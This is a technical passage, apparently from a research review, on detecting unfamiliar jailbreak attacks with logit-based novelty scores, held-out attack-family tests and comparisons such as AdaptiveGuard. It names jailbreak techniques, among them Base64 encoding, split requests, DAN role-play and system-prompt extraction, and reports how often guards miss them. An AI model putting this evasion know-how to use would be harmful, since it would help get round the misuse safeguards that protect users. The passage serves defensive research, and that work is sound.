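Another new attack gets logits of 1.5 for safe and −0.5 for unsafe. Its mean is also 0.5, but its half-gap is only 1, so its MaxLogit is 1.5, low enough to set off the alarm. The classifier still labels it safe, with a probability of 88%. The two attacks may be equally new and dangerous, but the alarm catches the second only because the classifier was less confident in its label.

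If z̄ stays near 0.5 for all prompts, a MaxLogit threshold of 3 corresponds to a gap of 5 between the two logits, or 99.3% confidence. Among prompts that the classifier labels safe, the alarm flags exactly those with an unsafe probability of about 0.7% or more. A team could build the same alarm without MaxLogit by keeping its usual blocking threshold and sending any prompt with an unsafe probability above 0.7% to a second check. The MaxLogit alarm would also flag prompts labeled unsafe with less than 99.3% confidence, but the service already blocks those.

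This weakens the idea that MaxLogit detects novelty that the classifier's own verdict misses. When a two-logit classifier confidently misses an attack, the "safe" logit is far above the other, so MaxLogit is high unless the mean logit z̄ is unusually low. The alarm may still be useful, because a second, lower threshold may catch many attacks that the first one misses.

### A single output

Many safe/unsafe classifiers produce only one raw score, z, which they turn into an unsafe probability:

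p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If a classifier outputs a single logit z, "the largest logit" has no fixed meaning. A developer who flags low values of z will flag the prompts that the classifier considers most clearly harmless. Converting z to a pair of logits doesn't settle the matter, because pairs with different maximums can give identical probabilities. With the safe logit first, (0, z) and (−z/2, z/2) are two such pairs. The maximum of the first is 0 for every prompt labelled safe, so it can't pick out suspicious prompts among them. The maximum of the second is |z|/2, which is low when the classifier is uncertain and ranks prompts exactly as the maximum softmax probability (MSP) does.

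*Reflex-Guard* reports such scores on unfamiliar kinds of attack. The system turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and passes it to a small classifier that blocks anything with an unsafe probability of at least 0.25. The test included harmful requests in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The system normally decodes these first, but without that step it caught only 7% of them, and their mean unsafe probability was 0.09.

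The table shows the reported probabilities, each converted into a raw score by z = log(p / (1 − p)). DrAttack breaks a harmful request into pieces and places them in harmless-looking templates.

| Prompts | Unsafe probability | Equivalent raw score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, median | 0.0003 | −8.1 |
| Harmless, highest of 2,000 | 0.027 | −3.6 |
| DrAttack, mean | 0.05 | −2.9 |
| Base64, not decoded, mean | 0.09 | −2.3 |
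| Base64, decoded first, mean | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Optimised suffixes, mean | 0.79 | 1.3 |

An unsafe probability of 0.09 indicates serious uncertainty for this classifier, because the highest of the 2,000 harmless prompts scored only 0.027. Whether a miss counts as confident depends on how its score compares with those of ordinary harmless prompts, so a miss at 0.09 isn't confident even though the classifier gives the prompt a 91% probability of being safe. A hesitation alarm set just above the harmless scores would flag an encoded prompt that scored 0.09, but the mean alone doesn't show how many encoded prompts score that high.

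DrAttack prompts show a similar pattern. The classifier caught none of the 60 at the usual threshold of 0.25 and all of them at 0.03, where it still flagged no harmless prompts. The reported range of 0.019 to 0.023 for most DrAttack scores can't be right if all 60 exceeded 0.03. The mean score of 0.05 and the detection rates at other thresholds (58% at 0.05 and none at 0.07) are consistent with scores above 0.03.

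These results are encouraging for an alarm based on hesitation, but the test favored the alarm in two ways. The harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts, so real traffic would probably include many more harmless prompts that score above 0.03. The researchers also chose 0.03 by trying thresholds on the DrAttack prompts, although someone who had seen only the harmless scores could have chosen nearly the same value.

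The fix in *Reflex-Guard* was to lower the threshold on the ordinary unsafe probability, as one would expect from the two-logit derivation. The system also scales every embedding to a length of 1 before classifying it, which removes the feature length that Vaze and colleagues consider the source of MaxLogit's success on images. A team that wants a novelty score from this type of classifier should record each embedding's length before scaling it.

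### One class per attack family

A classifier with more labels gives MaxLogit more to work with. Suppose it has three attack families and a harmless class, and two prompts get these logits:

| Prompt | Role-play | Split-up request | Encoded text | Harmless | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5.1 | −5.5 | −5.6 | 0.71 | 6 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 1.5 |

Prompt A is clearly an attack, and the classifier is uncertain only about which of two families it belongs to. Prompt B fits no label well, and the classifier labels it harmless because the other labels fit even worse. Both prompts have the same MSP, but a MaxLogit threshold of 3 flags only B. The four logits in each row average zero, so the difference in MaxLogit doesn't come from a shift in their overall level. If there were only two classes and their logits averaged zero, prompts with the same MSP would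 also have the same MaxLogit, because both scores would depend only on the gap between the two logits.

Using more labels may also partly address Li and colleagues' objection about features that the classifier never learns. Separating role-play, encoded text and split-up requests from one another requires more features than separating "attack" from "harmless", and some of the extra features may respond to a new family of jailbreaks. Harm-category labels are less suitable because people usually use new jailbreak methods to request familiar kinds of harm. A low MaxLogit over these labels is therefore more likely to indicate an unusual subject than an unusual method.

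Developers can also train a separate yes-or-no output for each class instead of one softmax over all classes. The loss then fixes the level of every logit by pushing it to be positive for its own class and negative for the rest, so a prompt that fits no class can get negative logits everywhere. Hendrycks and colleagues' good results on photographs with several labels came from networks of this kind. This design needs a separate output for harmless prompts, because without one, ordinary traffic would get negative logits everywhere and trigger the alarm.

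The main difficulty is that attack families overlap. Most of the 1,364 dialogues in *Guarding the Guardrails* carry several technique labels, and the paper's seven families occur 2,296 times in total. DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts, for example, combine a fictional frame with instructions that set the model's goals against each other. A softmax classifier must assign such a prompt to one family. Maple and colleagues label these prompts by their dominant mechanism, which keeps benchmarks tidy but trains a classifier to treat the other technique as absent. A separate yes-or-no output for each family avoids the forced choice. *JailBound* (2026) includes a class for attacks that combine several tactics, but such a broad class could make many new mixtures look familiar.

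Researchers also group jailbreak techniques into families in different ways. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, sorts thirteen techniques into three categories and puts optimised suffixes in the same category as encoded text and rare languages. *Guarding the Guardrails* puts attacks that rely mainly on ready-made optimised strings in a category outside its seven families. The choice of scheme would change which prompts a classifier learns to group together, and therefore which new prompts get a low score.

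Labels are also expensive. *Guarding the Guardrails* annotated its dialogues by hand. When GPT-5 was asked to name the techniques in 91 successful attacks, it found only 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. A cheaper model might do better on simple one-message prompts, but a team that labels its training data automatically should expect many errors.

Some families will also have too few examples for a network to learn a dependable class. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) lists fifteen jailbreak patterns, with 112 labelled examples of character role-play but four or fewer of each of seven others.

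The harmless class is probably the largest problem. It has to cover coding questions, recipes, legal letters and every other harmless request, in every language, while each attack class may contain only one kind of template. Uncommon but innocent requests will tend to lie at the edges of the harmless class and get lower logits. For any prompt that the classifier labels harmless, MaxLogit is the harmless logit. Adding attack classes can therefore improve detection on these prompts only indirectly, by changing the features the classifier learns.

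Classes can also differ in their usual logit level. Gursoy and Mansard note that image classifiers give some classes systematically larger logits without stronger evidence for them. If familiar harmless prompts average 9 and familiar role-play attacks average 5, flagging every score below 6 will catch most of the role-play, which the service already blocks, and miss a harmless-looking prompt whose score of 7 is unusually low for its class. Gursoy and Mansard subtract each class's average logit before computing the energy score. The same correction would work for MaxLogit, but setting a separate threshold for each predicted class is simpler.

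Neither correction deals with the variety inside the harmless class. Splitting that class into topics such as coding, health and translation might help, because each topic would then have its own class vector. Topic labels are easier to produce than attack labels, and confusing two harmless topics would do little damage. This appears to be untested on misuse classifiers.

The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard had a separate "injection" label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions by accident. Meta found the category too broad to be useful and reduced the classifier to two labels. A MaxLogit alarm on a multi-class output is worth testing if a team already has reliable family labels, but relabelling a whole training set just for the alarm is hard to justify without better evidence that it works.

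### Attack classifiers with an "unknown" option

No published classifier of jailbreak types appears to have an "unknown attack" label. The closest is from Hawkins and colleagues, who trained a set of BERT models to assign types to unlabelled jailbreaks. Each model separates one type from all the others, and a prompt can get several labels. They report an accuracy above 80% across the labels. In principle, a prompt that every model rejects could be labelled "unknown", but they used the models only to assign known types. They also studied new jailbreaks by holding out whole types, but the detector in that test labelled prompts as jailbreak or not.

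Network security offers closer parallels. *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a classifier trained on harmless network traffic and several types of attack. The researchers held out denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a server with requests, as the unknown class. They trained a second model to predict when the classifier was wrong, instead of reading the largest logit. The unknown attack made up half of their test set, a far larger share than a new jailbreak would have in an AI service's traffic.

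*From Flows to Functions* (2025) uses a rule much closer to MaxLogit. Its system identifies internet-connected devices by comparing their traffic with stored fingerprints, and it answers "UNKNOWN" if the highest similarity is more than three standard deviations below the training average. In a test on 22 types of device it wasn't trained on, the system rejected ten types more than 99% of the time and three others more than half the time. It usually mistook the remaining nine for known devices.

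Unlike jailbreaks, devices aren't designed to evade detection, so a jailbreak alarm may perform worse than these results suggest. The uneven results still matter, because a system that almost always rejects some new types and almost always accepts others can have a respectable average, but that average is a poor guide to how it will handle the next new type.

### Guards that write their verdict

Before a generative guard writes "safe" or "unsafe", it computes a logit for every token (word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands in all. MaxLogit could mean the largest of all these logits or the larger of the two verdict logits. In a well-trained guard the two values are usually equal, because one of the verdict words is nearly always the most likely next token.

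The two-class derivation needs a small change here. Let p_other be the total probability that the guard gives to every other token. For a safe training prompt, the slopes of the two verdict logits add up to:

(p_safe − 1) + p_unsafe = −p_other

Training therefore raises the sum of the two verdict logits as long as the guard gives other tokens any probability. If p_other is 0.2, the combined upward push is 0.2. Once the guard has learned to write only verdicts, p_other is close to zero and the push almost disappears. Training then mainly changes the gap between the two logits, as in a two-logit classifier.

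The class vectors in an ordinary two-logit classifier start as random numbers, however, whereas a language model already has vectors for "safe" and "unsafe" from its original training. The mean of these two vectors may indicate how well either word fits as the next token. A prompt that interferes with classification, for instance by instructing the guard to write something else, could then lower both logits. In that case, MaxLogit would reflect more than uncertainty between the two verdicts. This is again a prediction from the algebra that needs testing.

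Some model providers return log-probabilities but not logits, and MaxLogit can't be computed from log-probabilities. A log-probability is the logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, and this subtraction removes the logits' overall level. A team that relies on another company's guard may have to use the MSP instead.

### Detectors that read next-word logits

Two published detectors that use token logits are easy to mistake for MaxLogit alarms. The first, single-pass detection, uses logits from the model that answers the user. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that this model usually has one or two likely choices for the first token of its reply to a harmless prompt, and more for a jailbreak. They also found that logits were lower overall under attack.

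The detector is a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) trained on 250 numbers, which are the negative log-probabilities of the 50 highest-scoring tokens at each of the first five positions. Converting logits into log-probabilities removes any shift common to all the logits, so the detector doesn't receive the overall level that MaxLogit would use.

The detector learns from both attacks and harmless prompts. For Llama 2, the training data were 100 optimised-suffix attacks, 100 attacks from AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts, and 400 harmless texts. The test attacks came from the same two methods, so the detector is a closed-set classifier with unusual inputs. An open-set version would learn only what normal reply logits look like and flag departures from them. The differences Candogan and colleagues observed give some reason to try it.

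The second detector asks a language model to grade the prompt. In Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, the grader can be the answering model itself or a separate one. It reads the prompt twice, once with instructions to grade how malicious it is and once to grade how benign, each time from 0 to 9. Instead of accepting the digit that the model writes, the method takes the logits of the ten digits, turns them into probabilities and computes the average grade. With s⁺ for the malicious grade and s⁻ for the benign one, the default score is:

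s = ½ s⁺ + ½ (9 − s⁻)

A prompt with a malicious grade of 2 and a benign grade of 8 scores 1.5, which is close to harmless. The score measures judged harm, so a new attack with an unfamiliar method can still score high if the model detects the harm, but will score low if it doesn't. The score doesn't represent uncertainty separately. If the model gives all ten digits equal probability in both readings, the score is 4.5, the same as for a prompt that it confidently grades as moderately harmful. A MaxLogit alarm on the ten digits wouldn't solve this, because a high maximum would show only that the model strongly favours one grade, which could be a mistaken 0.

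## Building a test with whole attack families held out

Nobody can test an alarm on jailbreaks that don't exist yet, so the usual substitute is to withhold every example of one known attack family while building the classifier, then test the finished system on that family. It is easy to include part of the family by accident, which makes the alarm look better than it is.

### The protocol

1. Sort the attacks into families by method, and write down the sorting rule. A prompt that combines role-play with encoded text belongs to both families.
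2. Remove every prompt in one family, mixed prompts included, from the training data and from any data used to choose settings. If the classifier has a label for that family, delete the label too.
3. Train the classifier on the remaining attacks and on harmless prompts.
4. Set the alarm threshold on harmless prompts that the classifier didn't train on.
5. Score the removed family. Also score fresh harmless prompts, including some in the same style as the removed family, such as an encoded recipe.
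6. Put the family back, remove another, and train again from the start.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applies this procedure to whole datasets instead of families and writes it as:

result_i = Metric(f trained on everything except D_i, measured on D_i)

For step 4, *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the suspicion scores of harmless calibration prompts, where α is the target false-positive rate. With 10,000 harmless prompts and a 1% target, 100 prompts score above the threshold. The removed family must not influence the threshold or any other setting. Fomin chose which layer of each model to read partly by accuracy on the held-out datasets, so the held-out results may be slightly inflated.

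### What the score has to separate

Papers on new attacks often merge three different questions.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a score can separate a new attack family from known ones. It held out one of eleven attack methods at a time and measured the Mahalanobis distance between each prompt's internal representation and each known method. Its monitor reads a stream of prompts and raises an alarm when the recent ones don't fit any known method. Two versions detected 46% and 65% of switches to an unseen method. Methods close to a known one were the hardest to detect, with a correlation of 0.98 between a method's separation from known methods and its detection rate. Such a monitor could alert staff to a new method in circulation, but every prompt in the streams was an attack, so the results don't show how often it would flag ordinary traffic.

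Most published AUROC and recall figures measure how well the score separates the new family from harmless traffic. They cover every attack in the family, including those that the classifier already blocks.

When an alarm runs alongside a classifier, the most important thing to measure is whether it flags the new attacks that the classifier missed. Papers report this result least often.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches rather than by the unfamiliar inputs it detects. In their experiments, a monitor could detect unfamiliar inputs very well and still give a false impression of safety, and the best monitor by that measure wasn't the one that caught the most errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard and points out that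 a classifier also makes mistakes on familiar data.

### Recall among misses

A misuse alarm needs a narrower version of that standard, because a harmless prompt that the classifier wrongly blocks is not a problem the alarm can fix. For one held-out family:

recall among misses = missed attacks that the alarm flags / all attacks that the classifier labels safe

If the classifier catches a fraction r of the attacks in a family, and the alarm flags a fraction m of those the classifier misses, together they catch r + (1 − r)m of the family. The alarm adds (1 − r)m.

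Suppose a held-out family has 200 prompts, of which the classifier blocks 140 and misses 60. Two alarms flag the same share of harmless traffic:

| | Alarm A | Alarm B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 100 | 45 |
| Of those, already blocked by the classifier | 88 | 15 |
| Of those, missed by the classifier | 12 | 30 |
| Ordinary recall | 50% | 22.5% |
| Recall among misses | 20% | 50% |
| Recall of classifier and alarm together | 76% | 85% |

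Alarm A has more than twice the ordinary recall of Alarm B, but most of what it flags is already blocked. Alarm B catches two and a half times as many attacks that aren't already blocked.

Recall among misses needs a baseline. An alarm that flags 5% of all prompts at random will catch about 5% of the misses, so 5% recall at a 5% false-positive rate is no better than chance. For a two-logit classifier, a stricter baseline is a second, lower threshold on the unsafe probability, set to flag the same share of harmless prompts as MaxLogit does. MaxLogit is useful only if it catches more of the misses than this second threshold.

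The measure can also be noisy. In the example, catching 12 of 60 misses gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 32%. A classifier that catches 96% of a family misses only 8 of 200 prompts, which is too few to compare alarms. Papers should report the counts as well as the percentage.

In Qian and colleagues' results, an existing jailbreak detector called MTK blocked 39.7% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Adding a monitor raised this to 47.1% or 49.7%, depending on the version. By a rough calculation, the monitors caught about 12% and 17% of the attacks MTK had missed, while escalating a further 8.0% and 10.9% of the prompts. These figures assume that escalation always prevents the harmful reply, and they include some prompts sent before the switch to the new method. The monitors used distances between representations, so the result is only weak evidence of how MaxLogit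 would do.

### Why random splits mislead

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle the data, train on most of it and test on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this so that each part of the data is used once for testing. Every attack family and data source then appears in both the training and test sets.

Fomin measured how much this inflates a classifier's measured performance. The benchmark has about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and 47% of the prompts are malicious. It covers jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections (instructions meant to hijack a model, often hidden in emails or documents). The classifiers were linear probes on the activations of four language models. The table compares ordinary cross-validation with leaving out one dataset at a time.

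| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Using the datasets' official test splits didn't help. On Llama, they gave an AUROC of 0.997, because the test prompts still came from the same sources as the training prompts.

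One likely reason is that the classifier can recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Most of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so the source reveals the label. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the source dataset, and it was right 89.1% of the time on raw activations and 96.6% of the time on features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable parts. Single-class datasets are not the whole explanation, though, because the average gap was still 12.5 points across five datasets that mix attacks and harmless prompts.

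Fomin removed the 14 features that looked most like shortcuts, but the AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the data or removing the directions that identify a dataset, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The directions that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that identify an attack, so removing the dataset directions also damages the attack directions.

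Leaving out a dataset differs from leaving out an attack family because it changes the source and formatting as well as the method, and it may leave close relatives in training. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests with no elaborate disguise. Accuracy on the pair was 71.1% when Fomin left them out one at a time and 44.6% when he left both out together. For jailbreaks, the same change lowered accuracy only from 70.8% to 69.8%. This small drop offers limited reassurance because the jailbreak category contained just two datasets, and at least two of the mixed datasets outside it also include jailbreaks.

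### Withholding attack types

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) comes closer to the protocol. Akhi generated 5,441 prompts in 16 categories and withheld three attack types from training: encoded text, instructions split across variables, and attacks in other languages. The classifier was a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a mid-sized language model, with two output logits. Its accuracy was 100% on a random split but 75.5% with the three types withheld. Because 66% of the test prompts in the second case were attacks, labeling every prompt malicious would already score 66%.

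The breakdown shows where the errors came from:

| Attack type | In training? | Test prompts | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection inside a document | Yes | 190 | 100% |
| Override after a document | Yes | 133 | 100% |
| Split instructions | No | 180 | 88.1% |
| Other languages | No | 8 | 75.0% |
| Encoded text | No | 300 | 18.2% |

The classifier caught every attack of the types it had trained on, even though the test documents and attack wording were new for every type. It missed only attacks of withheld types, so the drop was due to the type and not merely to new wording. More than nine in ten of the misses were encoded prompts, so recall pooled across all misses would almost entirely reflect how an alarm handles encoded text. Each family therefore needs its own recall figure.

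Training on more prompts of the known types, or using a larger version of the model, did not consistently improve results. Adding just 24 examples of encoded and split attacks raised accuracy on the relevant subset from 66.7% to 96.5%, but it also taught the classifier to treat the format itself as a sign of misuse. Accuracy on a separate set of harmless encoded prompts fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The test would have missed this failure without harmless prompts in the new family's format. A novelty alarm could also flag harmless prompts because of their format.

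Hawkins and colleagues got much better results when they withheld one jailbreak type at a time. Their fine-tuned BERT classifier caught 98.3% of jailbreaks on ordinary random splits and nearly as many when the type was new:

| Type withheld | Caught | Related prompts still in training |
|---|---|---|
| Superior model ("act as a more powerful AI") | 100% | Other privilege-escalation types |
| Sudo mode (claimed administrator access) | 100% | Other privilege-escalation types |
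| Simulated jailbreaking | 96% | Other privilege-escalation types |
| Character role-play | 96% | A few other kinds of pretending |
| Ethical appeal | 92% | None in the same group |

The classifier did worst on the type with no close relatives, and Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the more distinct a strategy is, the less likely the classifier is to detect it. Several features of the test made it easier than detecting a new method in practice. Nearly all the jailbreaks (1,405 of 1,483) came from one collection. Other classifiers assigned most of the type labels and probably mislabeled some role-play prompts, which then stayed in the training data. The researchers also left out prompts made of seemingly random characters and prompts in languages other than English, which are among the least like ordinary jailbreaks.

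The two studies are compatible. A classifier trained on several kinds of persuasion in plain English may well recognise another kind, but it has little basis for recognising Base64 attacks if its training data included no Base64. An average over held-out families therefore depends heavily on which families the researchers chose.

### What classifiers learn instead of harm

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments to find out what such classifiers learn. They trained probes on the last-layer activations of several language models to separate harmful from harmless requests. Accuracy exceeded 98% on test data from the same sources as the training data, but fell sharply on harmful requests from other collections. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B that scored 99.5% on same-source data detected only 29.0% of HarmBench and 41.7% of AdvBench. With a different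 training set, it detected 7.5% and 15.2%.

A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was nearly as accurate as the probes on familiar sources, usually above 95%. A classifier can therefore be highly accurate on those sources without representing whether the text is harmful.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to replace the dangerous parts of each harmful request with harmless ones while keeping its grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these cleaned requests as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned requests using different sentence patterns, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The content was harmless in both versions, so the probes were responding to the sentence pattern.

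Vocabulary also affected the probes. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the questions. They had learned an easier signal, even though the language models could recognise harm. When the researchers asked the same models whether requests were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on AdvBench and HarmBench.

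These probes could learn shortcuts unusually easily, since each was trained on one harmful and one harmless source. Fomin's more varied training data led to a smaller loss in performance. A production classifier trained on varied synthetic data should lose even less, but varied sources alone did not eliminate the loss in Fomin's tests.

### A case where held-out families were easy

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a system that detects attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. The researchers withheld each of four attack families in turn and report that AdvGuard caught between 99.90% and 100% of the withheld family, with a mean of 99.98% and no false positives.

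The main reason is that the system classifies patterns of similar queries within a session. It links each query to the most similar earlier one, and a neural network then classifies the resulting graph by its shape and the strength of its links. All four families send many variations on one request, so they produce large, tightly linked groups. When one family is withheld from training, the other three still provide examples of the same behaviour. The network doesn't receive the queries' wording, which also protects it from learning trigger words.

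The comparison data also made the task easier. The harmless prompts were mostly unrelated single questions, such as maths problems and trivia, which seldom form large groups. The test sets contained equal numbers of attacks and harmless examples. In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues mixed the attacks with real conversations from WildChat, where people naturally ask follow-up questions. Recall was still 98%, but the false-positive rate rose to 3.4%. With attacks making up a tenth of the queries, this implies about one alarm in four was false.

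The 99.98% is good evidence that this system generalises across attacks that rely on repeated queries, but not that it would catch an attack that needs only one message. Before treating a held-out result as evidence about new attacks in general, a developer should ask which trait the held-out family shares with the training families and whether an attacker could do without it.

### Is a good closed-set classifier enough?

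Accuracy on known attacks is too easy to inflate to be a safe guide for building a misuse classifier, even though Vaze and colleagues found that accuracy on known classes correlates with detection of unknown ones. All four of Fomin's models had a cross-validation AUROC between 0.996 and 0.999, almost too close to tell apart. Llama had the lowest of the four, yet it beat both Qwen models by more than six points on left-out datasets. Akhi's classifier had a perfect score on its random split but missed more than four in five encoded attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues found that a probe with strong cross-validation results had large gaps on attack families absent from its training data.

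The correlation may still hold if teams measure accuracy in a way that shortcuts can't inflate, for instance on held-out sources. Nobody appears to have checked this for jailbreaks.

All the classifier results above concern labels, not novelty scores, so they show that new attack types can produce many misses but not how many of those misses are confident. Fomin's comparison includes a method based on the Mahalanobis distance, but it uses the distance to choose between "malicious" and "benign", not to flag inputs that are far from both. Akhi released the dataset and code, so recording the two logits for each missed prompt would be an easy first test of MaxLogit.

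### Leaks to check

Shared templates are the most common leak. In Akhi's random split, 70.1% of the test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt. A developer should search for near-duplicates across the split and keep all variants of a template on one side, including translations and paraphrases made to enlarge the dataset. Harmless duplicates also matter, because if copies of training prompts end up in the calibration data, harmless traffic looks more familiar than it is and the resulting threshold will cause too many false alarms. Fomin found that 10.5% of the benchmark consisted of exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless.

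Harmful requests can also leak from the training set into the test set. Researchers often generate several attack families from one list, such as AdvBench's 520 requests, so a classifier may recognise the request inside a supposedly new attack. Tehabsim and colleagues found an extreme case: the published prompts for SAA, a suffix attack, all contain the same request. They built a new set with 850 different requests and also tested those requests without the suffix. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of the original prompts and 11.2% of the new ones, so the repeated request had made little difference, but they needed the new set to show that. The safest design uses different requests in training and testing.

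Prompt length is a simpler clue that a prompt is a jailbreak. A role-play template may run to several hundred words, while many harmless test prompts are a single sentence. Scoring every prompt by length alone gives a baseline. If its AUROC is close to the alarm's, the test needs harmless prompts about as long as the jailbreaks, such as long stories or pasted documents.

Pretraining exposure is the hardest leak to rule out. ProtectAI v2, a public detector built on the same DeBERTa model, caught all 300 encoded prompts in Akhi's test, compared with 18.2% for the classifier trained without that type. Akhi considers this consistent with ProtectAI's training data covering a wider range of attacks. A family held out from one classifier may already be in another's training data, especially if the other is a guard built on a large language model. Developers usually can't undo such exposure, but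 they can include in the test families first published after the model's training data ends and report those results separately.

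## Results on unseen jailbreak types: logit scores and their rivals

A limited literature search found no tests of MaxLogit or maximum softmax probability (MSP) on jailbreak types withheld from training. The closest work found was by Candogan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, whose detectors use logits to recognise attacks or grade harm, not to measure novelty. The energy score, a smoothed version of MaxLogit, did poorly in the two comparisons that included it, although one of them is weak evidence about misuse classifiers. The other evidence comes from scores that use a model's internal activations or a second language model.

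### The same requests in four forms

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, first measured how much a disguise lowers an existing guard's catch rate. They took 100 harmful requests in plain English from Aegis, a collection of labelled prompts, and rewrote each one in three ways. SmartGPT stores pieces of the request as variables and asks an imaginary AI to join them. Code Chameleon hides the request inside program code. The third disguise was Base64. They then ran all four versions through LlamaGuard-8B, one of Meta's guard models:

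| Form of the request | Caught |
|---|---|
| Plain English | 72% |
| SmartGPT | 50% |
| Code Chameleon | 20% |
| Base64 | 12% |

The requests are the same in every row, so the disguise accounts for the drop. With 100 prompts per row, the figures are rough (the 95% confidence interval for Base64 runs from about 7% to 20%), but the gaps are too large to be due to chance. Yang, Fu and colleagues didn't train LlamaGuard, so they couldn't be sure its training data lacked these disguises. The test recorded only verdicts, so it doesn't show how many misses had high confidence scores.

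### How the Mahalanobis distance works

The Mahalanobis distance is the score that logit scores most often compete with. It measures how far an input's feature vector lies from the training average, relative to how much the training data vary in that direction. For a feature vector f, a training mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together:

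d(x) = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Suppose a guard has two features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that nearly always rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.9). The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.8 units from the mean in a straight line. But the Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for (2, 2) and 8.9 for (2, −2), because training inputs almost never combine a high value of one feature with a low value of the other, even though each value is ordinary on its own.

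The distance covers every direction in feature space, including those that don't affect MaxLogit because they are at right angles to the class vectors. But it requires access to the guard's activations and enough data to estimate the covariance matrix, which has about 295,000 distinct entries for 768 features.

### AdaptiveGuard: the energy score against the Mahalanobis distance

Yang, Fu and colleagues built their own guard from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 137 million parameters, and trained it to label prompts safe or unsafe. The training data were 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts from Aegis. They added a second loss, with the same weight as the usual cross-entropy, computed from the energy score E:

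L = mean of max(0, E − m_in)² over familiar prompts + mean of max(0, m_out − E)² over jailbreaks

The first term penalises familiar prompts whose energy is above the limit m_in, and the second penalises jailbreaks whose energy is below m_out. The jailbreaks were 17,176 prompts from JailbreakV-28K, a public collection. They were used only for this loss, not to teach the guard its two labels.

The test set contained 1,050 jailbreaks, 105 from each of ten methods. The methods included well-known role-play templates such as DAN, several ciphers, translation into Zulu, and the three disguises in the LlamaGuard test. The researchers compared these jailbreaks with 954 ordinary prompts, 314 safe and 640 plainly worded unsafe requests. A good novelty score should not flag either group of ordinary prompts, since the guard had trained on similar ones.

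They compared four scores on the same guard:

- the Mahalanobis distance to the nearer of the "safe" and "unsafe" averages
- the energy score
- a likelihood ratio, which compares the prompt's probability under the model with its probability under a background model
- the disagreement between several models, or between repeated runs of one model

The paper tests each score with thresholds at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of the training prompts' scores. The Mahalanobis distance did best at the 99th percentile, with 95.5% recall, 96.8% precision (the share of flagged prompts that were attacks) and an F1 score, which combines the two, of 96.1%. The paper also says the system flagged 992 of the 1,050 attacks, which would make the recall 94.5% rather than 95.5%. Later experiments in the paper use about 100 flagged prompts from each jailbreak method, so no method seems to have escaped detection.

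These figures imply that the system flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. The threshold would have flagged 1% of the guard's training prompts, so the fresh prompts scored as less familiar. The paper doesn't report how many of the 33 were safe, so the false-positive rate on harmless prompts could be from zero to 10.5%.

The energy score had a lower F1 than the Mahalanobis distance at every threshold. The paper gives its results only as a chart and describes the energy score's balance of precision and recall as worse.

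This is the closest published result to a test of MaxLogit on new jailbreaks. With two logits, the energy score and minus MaxLogit differ by at most about 0.7, so MaxLogit would have ranked the prompts almost identically if the extra loss spread the energies over several units. The extra loss also favoured the energy score by directly training the logits' overall level to separate familiar prompts from jailbreaks, yet the energy score still lost. Ordinary training barely affects the mean of the two logits, as the two-class derivation showed, so the energy score would probably do worse on a guard trained without the extra loss.

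One possible reason is that the two scores use different parts of the network. The logits come from the last token's final-layer state, which training adjusts to predict the label. The distance uses an average over all the tokens one layer earlier, which may keep more information about the prompt's format and language.

### What made the AdaptiveGuard test easier

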